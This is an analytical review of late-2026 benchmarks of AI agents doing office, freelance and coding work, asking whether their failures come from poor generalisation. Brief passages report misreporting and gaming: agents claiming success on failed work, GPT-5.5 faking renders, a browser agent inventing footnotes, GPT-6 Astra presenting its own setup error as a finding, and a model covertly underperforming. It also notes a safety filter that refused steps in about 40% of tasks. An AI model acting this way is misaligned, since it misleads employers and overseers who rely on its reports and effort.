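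GPT-6.2 Astra was nevertheless the best of the 11 models. At its highest reasoning effort, it solved 68.2% of the days on a single run. On the 94 days for which it had three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. Averaged over all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet on their own. They passed 76.3% of the checks that depended on their relations with other people, not counting those on discretion and fairness. They passed 61.3% of the discretion and fairness checks, where a common failure was to give away a secret while refusing to reveal it.

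When Barres and colleagues let models reason for longer, failures to do something required fell by 30%, but failures to hold back from something forbidden fell by only 10%. Scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability correlated strongly with how often a model passed most checks (0.87) but weakly with how often it kept a confidence (0.30). This suggests that the failures may not all decline together as models improve. However, only 36 checks concerned confidences, and the three strongest configurations failed 31% of them, compared with 48% for the three weakest.

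CoworkerBench also compares agents with people, which is rare. Barres and colleagues reviewed nine similar tests, including ORGWorld, and found none that had people do the agent's work and reported their scores. In their own study, professionals working alone met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of the days. In the comparison with agents, participants had an AI assistant on most days. The average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the participants on technical checks and 21 points higher on most organisational checks, but had no clear lead on discretion and fairness.

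The participants' 94% failure rate clearly overstates how often people fail a day's work in real offices. The participants were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so Barres and colleagues treat the human scores as a lower bound. The agents' scores are biased in both directions. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, which makes the test harder than a random selection of office days. But the automated judge sometimes passed a run that human reviewers would have failed, which raises the scores. The study shows that the best agent is unreliable, but not whether it is less reliable than an employee who knows the firm and works at a normal pace.

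### Why 65% is still a failed task

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two models' work met, on average, 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of it if an employee had submitted it.

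The requirements differ in difficulty and importance, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The models suggested promising research directions, which is fairly easy, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like that could meet every requirement about layout, clarity and statistics and still have a false conclusion.

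Someone also has to find out which 35% is wrong. Suppose an employee needs eight hours to do a task from scratch and two hours to check an AI draft. If the faults are separate, repairing 35% of the work takes about 2.8 hours, so the draft saves 3.2 hours. If the experiment was set up wrongly, the employee has to start again and spends ten hours instead of eight. On these figures, using the drafts saves time on average as long as no more than about six in ten have to be redone from scratch. So an agent that fails every task can still be useful as an assistant, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't take over the task.

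Coding agents can pass most of their tests but complete very few assignments. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 assignments in a simulated engineering firm where 26 colleagues each knew part of what the program had to do. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests of new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When GPT-6 Astra and another model were given all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no larger share of the assignments. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

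The gap is smaller on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had an average score of 77.4% and passed 56 tasks (45.9%). The next four models passed between 51 and 53, so their order means very little.

People don't score 100% on such projects either. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) paid finance professionals to do the same work as the AI systems, building complete spreadsheet models of companies, for example to value a takeover. Other professionals graded ten of these jobs by hand. The human experts averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8%. GPT-5.4 outscored the expert on three of the ten jobs and took about an hour for each, compared with 18 hours for the expert.

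The graders also judged that one spreadsheet by the human experts, two by GPT-5.4 and six by Opus 4.6 would take longer to repair than to rebuild. A score of 77% therefore usually meant usable work in this test, and a score in the low seventies often did. No single percentage separates success from failure, and Epoch's verdict depends on its staff's judgement of each piece of work rather than on the number 65. Krumdick and colleagues tested models from early 2026, so their comparison probably understates what later models can do.

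Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. This lends a little support to the view that failures recede, but it also makes later results harder to interpret. If researchers remove tasks once a model can do them, models will keep falling short on the tasks that remain. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees in the November round. That result is fair for the tasks still in the test but slightly understates how well models can do Epoch's work as a whole.

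### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 paid projects from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each project, by their own account, and charged about $600. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, which is close to an acceptance rate.

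When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had passed 38 projects, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%.

The agents' working conditions had also improved. In the first round they had one hour and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Some of the increase must come from these changes. But Claude Opus 4.5 was still at about 4% after an earlier improvement in software and time limits, so better models probably account for much of the rise.

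Many of the projects involve 3D modelling, video, animation, architecture or product design. The researchers chose projects whose results graders could judge by looking or listening, which favoured multimedia work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. A model may do badly at these because it can't see well or can't operate design software, so the index is only partly relevant to Bouchard's claim about work with plenty of text. It is more relevant to Bouchard's prediction that scores on hand-graded realistic tasks would stay near zero. Scores were close to zero in October 2025, but not by July 2026.

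The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on jobs that took freelancers longer, so it doesn't calculate time horizons like METR's from these data. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models fail at it, while a model can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The index mixes many trades, and differences between trades could hide an effect of job length within each trade. A two-minute animation may well be harder for an agent than a one-minute animation, even if both are easier than transcribing a song.

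Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the evaluators with an agent. It set the automated judge's threshold so that its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one, about 3.3%. The judge then passed far too much of the newer models' work:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
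| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One project asked for photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the pictures. A client who opens the 3D file would see this at once, but an agent that is poor at using design software is unlikely to check.

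Automated judges are too generous elsewhere too. Krumdick and colleagues found that a detailed list of criteria made their judge's scores follow the experts' much more closely, but the judge still overrated the spreadsheets. For CoworkerBench, five models judged from transcripts whether the agent had handled a workday well, without seeing the list of checks. Four of the five approved more than half of the failed days. The regular judge, which had the list, agreed with human reviewers about 95% of the time. Automated grading therefore seems reasonably safe when a person has written down what could go wrong and the judge can see it in the text. Without those conditions, a rising score may partly reflect work that looks better than it is.

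### Finding what the job needs

Office workers are rarely handed only the documents they need. To find out how much this matters, Hua and Lian (2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company in *WorkWorlds* from records that a real one had donated. Two experts wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as assessing a product's shelf life. In half of the runs, agents could open every file that the employee in the relevant position could see, up to 775 in total. In the other half, they got only the files that one of the experts had selected, usually about nine.

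The three agents together met 76.7% of the criteria with files an expert had selected and 68.0% with the full set. The difference came from searching. The agents read the evidence they needed 90.4% of the time with the selected files and 72.8% of the time with the full set. When they had read it, they did about equally well with the selected files (82.7%) and the full set (84.2%). Claude Opus 5 was the best agent in both conditions, with 85.8% for the selected files and 79.5% for the full set.

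Expert selection didn't always help. In a task about defending the validation of a manufacturing process, agents did 13 percentage points worse with the selected files, perhaps because the experts had left out records that explained the others. For the same task, switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the score by 6.6 points on average. These figures are rough because they come from only eight tasks at one company, but they suggest that a benchmark's choice of files can easily change agents' scores by several points.

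Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers routine work in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Zapier sells software that connects business applications, and it built the tasks from patterns in its customers' use. In one task, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains deals with three companies whose names start with "Meridian". Two spreadsheets contain out-of-date rows, so the agent should use the newest exchange rate, which converts €120,000 to $156,000, and the newest customer category. The rule about whom to notify is in an old email. The agent must also notify a second team because the customer's parent company has an urgent support case open.

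A program then checks six conditions in the final data, including that three other teams did not receive the notice. The agent must meet all six to pass. This standard is fair because sending a notice to the wrong team is a real mistake and none of the steps needs specialist knowledge.

The best AutomationBench scores in late 2026 ranged from 43.3% in human resources to 68.0% in marketing and operations. In customer support, the best was 46.0%, less than half of GPT-5.5's score on the simulated telephone-support test. AutomationBench's support tasks can involve several applications and scattered rules, so an agent may have to do more than follow a written procedure. Zapier's analysis of some earlier models found that they usually reported success when they had failed, so an employer could not have relied on their reports to decide which jobs to check. This happened in 72% of the failures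 by Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Google's Gemini.

Some low scores come from safety filters rather than a lack of skill. Claude Fable 5.1's filter refused steps in about 40% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 had to take those steps instead. Together they scored 31.4%, and Zapier leaves that score out of the rankings by business function.

ShellBench is a similar test from the OpenClaw Foundation, the organisation behind the OpenClaw harness. It combines short requests with untidy collections of emails, calendar exports, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026, even agents with the leading models failed to complete about four in ten tasks.

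The table puts the six tests side by side. CoworkerBench and FrontierFinance tested people as well, so their rows include a human score.

| Test and source | Date of result | Task | Scoring rule | Best model and score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, Rubio-Licht | November 2026 | 100 everyday requests in untidy workspaces | Whole task completed | Leading models, about 60% | — |
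| CoworkerBench, Barres and colleagues | November 2026 | 100 workdays among simulated colleagues | Every check passed | GPT-6.2 Astra, 68.2% on one run and 50.0% on all three | 6.2%, alone and at eight times normal speed |
| WorkWorlds, Hua and Lian | September 2026 | 8 tasks at a pharmaceutical company, with all its visible files | Share of criteria met | Claude Opus 5, 79.5% | — |
| AutomationBench, Zapier | Late 2026 | More than 600 jobs across 47 simulated applications | Every condition met in the final data | From 43.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, human resources) to 68.0% (Gemini 4 Neon, marketing) | — |
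| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Snorkel AI | Late 2026 | 122 long professional tasks | Task passed | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9% | — |
| FrontierFinance, Krumdick and colleagues | April 2026 | Financial models in spreadsheets, ten of them graded by hand | Share of rubric points | GPT-5.4, 70.9% | 77.2% |

The percentages for WorkWorlds and FrontierFinance are rubric scores, so they can't be compared directly with the others. If Hua and Lian had required Opus 5 to meet all the criteria at once, it would surely have scored well below 79.5%.

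### What these tests leave out

In a February 2026 critique for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, a Mercor test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They expected higher scores on all three to go along with greater practical usefulness. But they argued that even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. In each test the agent gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. A real client may change the brief halfway through or answer questions that the instructions didn't cover.

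GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide only the information that the task needs, though Brand and Burnham consider this fairly realistic for freelance work. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but all three leave out a company's wider policies and plans. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are also set at a time that has now passed, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a newer model can look up what happened.

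Brand and Burnham think that if models scored highly, jobs would change much as programming has changed with coding agents, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it. Results since then mostly support this view. On GDPval, the tidiest of the three, models were beating or matching professionals in most comparisons by April. In October and November, no model met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff.

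Later tests address part of the critique. ORGWorld and CoworkerBench add colleagues, deadlines and events during the day, and WorkWorlds adds the files that a company accumulates. All three are still simulations. The colleagues in CoworkerBench may be more patient than real ones, and the agent is always on its first day at a small organisation. None of these tests measures whether an agent is better at a job after three months.

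Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think GDPval and Agents' Last Exam are wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy or from the government's list of occupations. Their own test concentrates on fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where the best models could be most valuable. That focus is sensible for comparing the newest models but wrong for testing Bouchard's claim about ordinary work.

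Bouchard's first assertion applies only to stable tasks with plenty of text. Of the tests above, CoworkerBench, ORGWorld, AutomationBench and ShellBench fit best, because office correspondence and business procedures are familiar subjects and the rules don't change while the agent works. CoworkerBench also verified that the agent could have learned each rule from its surroundings, so the agent's failures are harder to blame on missing information. FrontierFinance fits well too, because companies publish their accounts and valuation methods are standard, but its results are for older models. WorkWorlds meets both conditions but has only eight tasks.

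Agents' Last Exam covers so many industries that its total score is a poor measure of performance on text-rich work. Epoch's tasks are a mixture of writing and data analysis, which involve plenty of text, and AI research, which changes constantly. Most of the Remote Labor Index covers work that lacks plenty of text data. On the four tests that best fit both conditions, the leading models of late 2026 still failed between about 30% and 57% of the time, depending on the test and the kind of work.

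## Whether poor generalisation causes the failures

The leading agents of late 2026 still failed at much ordinary office work, but these failures alone don't show that they generalise poorly. An agent that pays a supplier twice may not have seen the record of the first payment, may have misread a scanned invoice, or may have made a slip that it wouldn't repeat. To find out which, a tester can change one feature of the task and run it again. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so such experiments are their best evidence.

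Reading the agent's log is quicker but less reliable. *JarvisGUI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves on to another device before a file has finished uploading. The agent may have lost track of the file's path, clicked the wrong button or misread the upload as complete, and its actions look the same in each case.

### Missing information and unclear instructions

Often a worker knows something that the model doesn't. A company that sells AI tax software makes this argument in Accounting Today's *"AI can't do accounting" benchmarks are asking the wrong question*. About a quarter of the files that a preparer needs for a tax return are emails, client notes and old working papers rather than tax documents. In the company's first pilot, accuracy fell short where these were missing. The company has an interest in blaming the inputs and gives no figures for the pilot, but its explanation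 is easy to test by giving the agent the missing files and checking whether it then gets the return right.

An agent may also fail to open a file it could have opened, which caused 175 failed checks when Hua and Lian gave agents their simulated company's full archive. Or it may read the relevant fact and not use it, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classes separately from lacking the information. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reading a fact without using it was common on everyday requests. They graded each part of an agent's output separately. In four high-scoring configurations, 7.5 of every 100 parts lost marks because the model never looked into something the user obviously needed, and another 9.0 because the model looked into it but left it out of the finished work or buried it. For example, when one user wanted wage figures for software developers,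 GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that the official figures also count testers but didn't mention this in its table or summary.

It is harder to tell whether a failure comes from unclear instructions or poor work. Another user in the same study planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term letting and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol mentioned that the property had to be legally eligible but didn't check the local rules. A tester could add "check whether short-term letting is allowed" to the request. If the model then checks the rules well, it had the skill but didn't infer that the user needed the check. The tester should also give the original request to competent people. If they miss the legal question too, the request was unclear. If nearly all of them think of it, the model lacks something they have.

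Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGym2*, measured how much such conditions matter. Their 437 tasks require agents to search the web from vague descriptions, clean and analyse untidy data, or find and combine online tools. They tested 15 models, all from 2025. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 46.2% over three runs. The researchers then made parts of the test easier, one condition at a time:

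| What they changed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before | after | GPT-5, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent information that it had had to find in cluttered files | 18.7% | 33.3% | 49.6% | 61.7% |
| Gave the agent the tools that it had had to discover | 26.9% | 33.3% | 46.8% | 53.6% |
| Removed noise, such as details that a user had misremembered | 25.0% | 27.8% | 40.7% | 48.2% |

Every score rose, so some of the failures came from these conditions. Giving GPT-5 the hidden information helped most, but it removed only about a quarter of the model's failures on those tasks. Each of the other changes removed about an eighth. GPT-5 still failed between 38% and 52% of the time on the easier versions.

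The improvement doesn't necessarily count against Bouchard either. If a model practised on tidy requests and real users write untidy ones, its trouble with untidy requests is a case of distribution shift. Human scores on both versions would help test this explanation. If people's scores drop as much as GPT-5's when a request contains a false memory, the request itself causes the drop.

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the failures by type. On average, incorrect analysis accounted for 24.0% of them and insufficient exploration for 22.8%. The most common type varied by task: stopping too early in web searches (35.2%), misinterpreting the instructions in data analysis (27.0%), and relying on a prior belief without checking it in tasks that required unfamiliar tools (24.7%).

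These categories overlap. In one of the data tasks, some countries had dropped out of a table of doctor numbers because, according to its notes, their values were missing or could not be inferred. The agent deleted every row with a missing value without exploring the data properly, which Xi and colleagues count as both insufficient exploration and a misinterpreted instruction. The share of failures in each category also depends on where researchers collect them. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 65.5% of the failures reported on the software site GitHub concerned carrying out actions, such as calling a tool or editing a file, compared with 17.4% of those in the research literature.

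### Small errors that accumulate

Small errors add up over a working day, as the scores on ORGWorld showed. With 20 duties a day and independent mistakes, an agent that gets each duty right 98.2% of the time finishes 70% of its days without a mistake, and one that gets each right 92.3% of the time finishes only 20%:

$$0.982^{20} \approx 0.70, \qquad 0.923^{20} \approx 0.20 .$$

A person who got each duty right 98.2% of the time, and never caught a mistake afterwards, would also spoil three days in ten.

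The calculation assumes that all the duties are equally hard and that mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that an agent does 19 duties perfectly but manages the twentieth, reconciling payments in foreign currencies, only a fifth of the time. It also finishes 20% of its days, though its average success rate per duty is 96%. This agent has a specific gap, which may well be a failure to generalise, but we can't tell it from an agent that makes scattered mistakes using only the score for whole days.

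*Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that mistakes also cluster, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. An agent might get confused on 15% of days and do half its duties wrong on those days, but get 99.8% of them right on the others. Its average per duty is again 92.3%, yet it gets through about 82% of its days without a mistake, instead of the 20% expected if mistakes were independent. So an employer can't work out from the average alone how often a day's work will be flawless.

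A tester can tell scattered slips from a gap by repeating the same day many times. Slips will turn up in different places, whereas a gap will make the system fail at the same duty nearly every time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) applies this reasoning to 11 families of models. It treats tasks that a model always fails as a sign of missing capability, and tasks with mixed results as a sign of unreliability.

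The published AgentGym2 scores allow a similar estimate. GPT-5 solved 65.7% of the tasks at least once in three runs, so it failed the other 34.3% every time. Those tasks account for about 64% of its failed runs. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 83%. If the failures were slips scattered across the tasks, these shares would normally be lower.

Three runs are too few to be sure about any single task, though. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task will fail it three times in a row about a third of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding model that attempted each of 263 tasks between 6 and 31 times and never solved 59% of them. By the paper's calculation, a task with a one-in-ten chance of success will still go unsolved in eight attempts 43% of the time. Ruling out a one-in-ten chance with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row. Even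 then, the cause could be a missing file or a vague instruction, since these are the same on every run.

### Misread screens, and Ho's attempt to automate his job

Agents that work by looking at a screen have an extra way to fail. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, saw this when he tried to automate three tasks from his own work, an attempt he describes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, February 2026). He chose tasks that he expected to be fairly difficult for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

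One newsletter publisher usually spends about two tedious hours moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, one of them the newsletter platform Substack. Claude, attempting the task through a browser extension, opened a menu and then reported that nothing had opened. It then copied the article block by block. On a second attempt, it scrolled down the page and read it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to Substack but left out some of the footnotes and made up the ones it included. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

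If an agent fails this way on screen, a tester can let it do the same job through code. *Anchor* (2026) compares the two methods on identical tasks in business software. Agents that wrote code did better than agents that operated the screen, and GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 a task with code and $17.65 in a browser. The two kinds of agent also had different tools, so the screen may not explain the whole difference. But an agent that can do a job in code and not with a mouse understands the job well enough.

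Ho's other two tasks went wrong for different reasons. He asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but its predictions were far from the original's and it lacked a feature for comparing settings. Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress. The draft explained one forecasting error with a string of unsupported claims. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. He blamed poor data analysis and charts, and the model's ignorance of his preferences, more than the prose.

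He gave AI a 5% chance of writing such an article to his standard by the end of 2026, and about a 10% chance for each of the other tasks. This is one person's experience, using models from early in the year with little effort to get the best out of them. Still, it shows that several of these causes can affect one job within a few hours.

### Weak judgement of quality, and Mollick's trials

By November, errors of fact had become less noticeable to some people. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes several trials of Claude Fable 5.2. In one, Mollick asked the model to find a fun way to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The model researched the course, built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, and had other agents criticise every word and check the claims against the sources.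 Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors.

The first version was an accurate but joyless website for a fifteen-week course, with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had caught none of them itself, despite all those critics.

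A model that can improve a dull website as soon as somebody calls it dull has the skill to make a better one but lacks the judgement to see that it should. A tester could confirm this by asking the model to rank several finished versions and comparing its ranking with that of experienced editors. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

His trials also include some evidence that the model can generalise. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps to figure out how the lights, knob and joystick worked, then produced six playable games on the first try. This success may partly reflect its training, because some of the games, such as Simon, are very familiar, and AI companies train their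 models most heavily for programming. The trials also come from one enthusiast with early access to the model, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

### A model that does less than it can

A low score may also reflect how much effort the model made. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly worked below its ability on some kinds of task. More often, a setting limits the effort. In EverydayBench, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.9% of the tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 45.5% at its highest. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis for large companies, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points when its effort was raised from low to medium, 5.9 from medium to high and 4.0 from high to extra-high.

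The harness can make as much difference. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of the EverydayBench tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 13.0% in Qwen Code, although the Codex runs also used a higher effort setting. Researchers can test for this cause by keeping the model and task fixed while varying the effort, the harness or the way the request is framed. If the model succeeds under any of these conditions, it already had the ability. It's reasonable to blame poor generalisation only for failures that remain at the model's best settings.

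### Failing with everything supplied

Bouchard's explanation would gain support if a model failed even when given all the information it needed. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks this with 1,899 tasks. Each comes with material the model can't have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. Without the material, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

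In one task, a user wants to send hazardous goods by drone and demands a function that would override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that the manual contains no such function. But the safe procedure it offered instead left out the airspace request that the manual requires, and never entered the drone's number or destination.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that these failures come from an inability to learn new rules. In the paper's runs, GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the requirements and solved 22.6% of the tasks. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, so if mistakes were independent, the model would have met every requirement in only about 1% of the tasks ($0.76^{16.6}$). Part of the difference arises because some tasks have far fewer requirements than others, but the mistakes are probably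 also concentrated in certain tasks.

Zhong and colleagues looked at 281 tasks that the model had failed by a single requirement. In three-quarters of them, it had the facts right but broke a local rule about form or procedure, such as the exact warning to print when an event number is missing. Nearly all of these rules were in the material. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to list the rules before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of them. Its score rose to 28.1% when they had it write such a list, answer, check the answer against the list and make repairs. So the model could find most of the rules but didn't reliably follow them. A new employee who did this would seem careless rather than unable to learn. But even with this help the model failed 72% of the tasks, and carelessness may not account for all of those failures.

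Training also helps, and the benefit extends beyond the kind of document used in training. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model trained on altered versions of public documents. Its accuracy improved more on CL-bench's fictional material, from 17.5% to 32.9%, than on public documents, from 9.0% to 14.1%. This is weak evidence that more training will reduce failures. In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still cited 28.1% as the best result on the full benchmark, but that score came from a 2025 model, and later models may do much better.

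### Common and rare versions of the same job

A more direct test of generalisation compares a common version of a task with a rare one that is equally hard. A model that has learned the method should do about equally well on both, while one that depends on similar examples in its training data should do worse on the rare version. Most such experiments use puzzles or arithmetic, but two studies from 2026 use programming, which is closer to paid work.

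In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave five models the same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. One large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, but only 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml. Accuracy still hardly varied between the languages, except that one small model, Gemma, did much worse in OCaml. But the models produced between 1.28 and 1.69 times as much text to solve a problem in OCaml as in Python, partly because they kept writing programs that didn't compile.

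They could make use of the extra attempts because they could run the tests and see what had failed. Office work seldom provides such a check. An agent that posts a payment to the wrong account gets no error message, so a weakness that only slows down programming could leave errors in a company's books.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents in four much rarer languages, which their inventors never meant for practical use. Programs in one of them, Brainfuck, are long strings of punctuation marks. The problems were simple, such as sorting numbers, and models solve nearly all of them in Python. The six agents scored within 6.6 percentage points of each other on a standard test of ordinary programming, but their averages in the four rare languages ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for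 GPT-5.4 at its highest effort.

The best agents avoided writing Brainfuck directly by writing Python programs that generated it. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. A written description of the method didn't help weaker agents. With ready-made Python helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved problems to 64, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

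The models' performance collapsed when they had to write Brainfuck, the rare language, directly, and Bouchard could cite this as evidence of poor generalisation. But Brainfuck is extremely awkward for people too, so the two versions of the task weren't equally hard. Two models also invented the workaround without any hint, and finding a way to use familiar skills on an unfamiliar problem is a useful kind of generalisation. The wide gap between models suggests that the weakness varies a lot within deep learning, which casts some doubt on the view that it's fundamental.

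On this evidence, weak generalisation probably causes some of the failures in practical work, but nobody has measured how many. None of these studies tests office work by giving the AI full information, repeating the runs, and comparing common versions of a task with rare ones that are equally hard. Researchers could do this with bookkeeping by preparing two sets of accounts that trained bookkeepers find equally difficult, one in a common layout and one in a layout that hardly ever appears in public. They would give the agent every file and complete instructions, then run it thirty times on each set at its highest effort. If the agent kept getting the same entries wrong in the rare layout and right in the common one, poor generalisation would be by far the best explanation.

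## Whether language models learn rules or surface patterns

Researchers have long run experiments like this on tasks much simpler than bookkeeping. They change a task's wording, its numbers or how common it is, but keep the rule it requires the same, and see whether the model still succeeds.

A model can be tested on addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62, because 7 and 5 make 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. In base 9, 7 and 5 make one nine and three ones, so you write 3, carry 1 and get 63. A model that answers 62 has added in base 10. The tester has to choose sums whose answers differ between the two bases, because about a quarter of all two-digit sums in base 9 have the same answer in both. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in either base.

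In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit addition problems in each base tested and asked it to work step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it interpreted "base 9" correctly, they also asked it which number follows a given one, and it got 90% right. Misinterpretation of the instructions therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop.

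### New combinations and reversed facts

Lake and Baroni (2017) ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They trained small networks themselves, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 generated commands, such as "jump twice" and "walk around left", with the action sequences that carry them out. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best score was 20.8%.

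In the hardest version, the training data contained "jump" only by itself but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. A person who knows what "walk twice" means can immediately work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. The networks may have failed because they hadn't grouped "jump" with the other actions. In one network, the internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 out of a possible 1, while nothing had a similarity to "jump" above 0.15. Accuracy on new "jump" commands rose to 38.3% when training included 8 combinations with "jump", and to 88.4% when it included 32.

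*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network that sees "jump" only in isolation may have no evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore tested new arrangements of words that the networks had already seen in combinations, and found considerable but incomplete generalisation. The design of the network also mattered. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported substantially better results from a network that handled word order and word meaning separately. Convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, also did better, though *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were not systematic.

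By 2022, large language models could solve SCAN with the right prompt. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 examples that showed how to break a command into parts, and it got at least 99% of commands right, even the longer ones. With ordinary step-by-step examples, it got only 16% right. The failure has nearly vanished on this test, but the test has also become easier, because language models learn from ordinary English, which is full of phrases like "jump twice", and the SCAN commands had been public for years.

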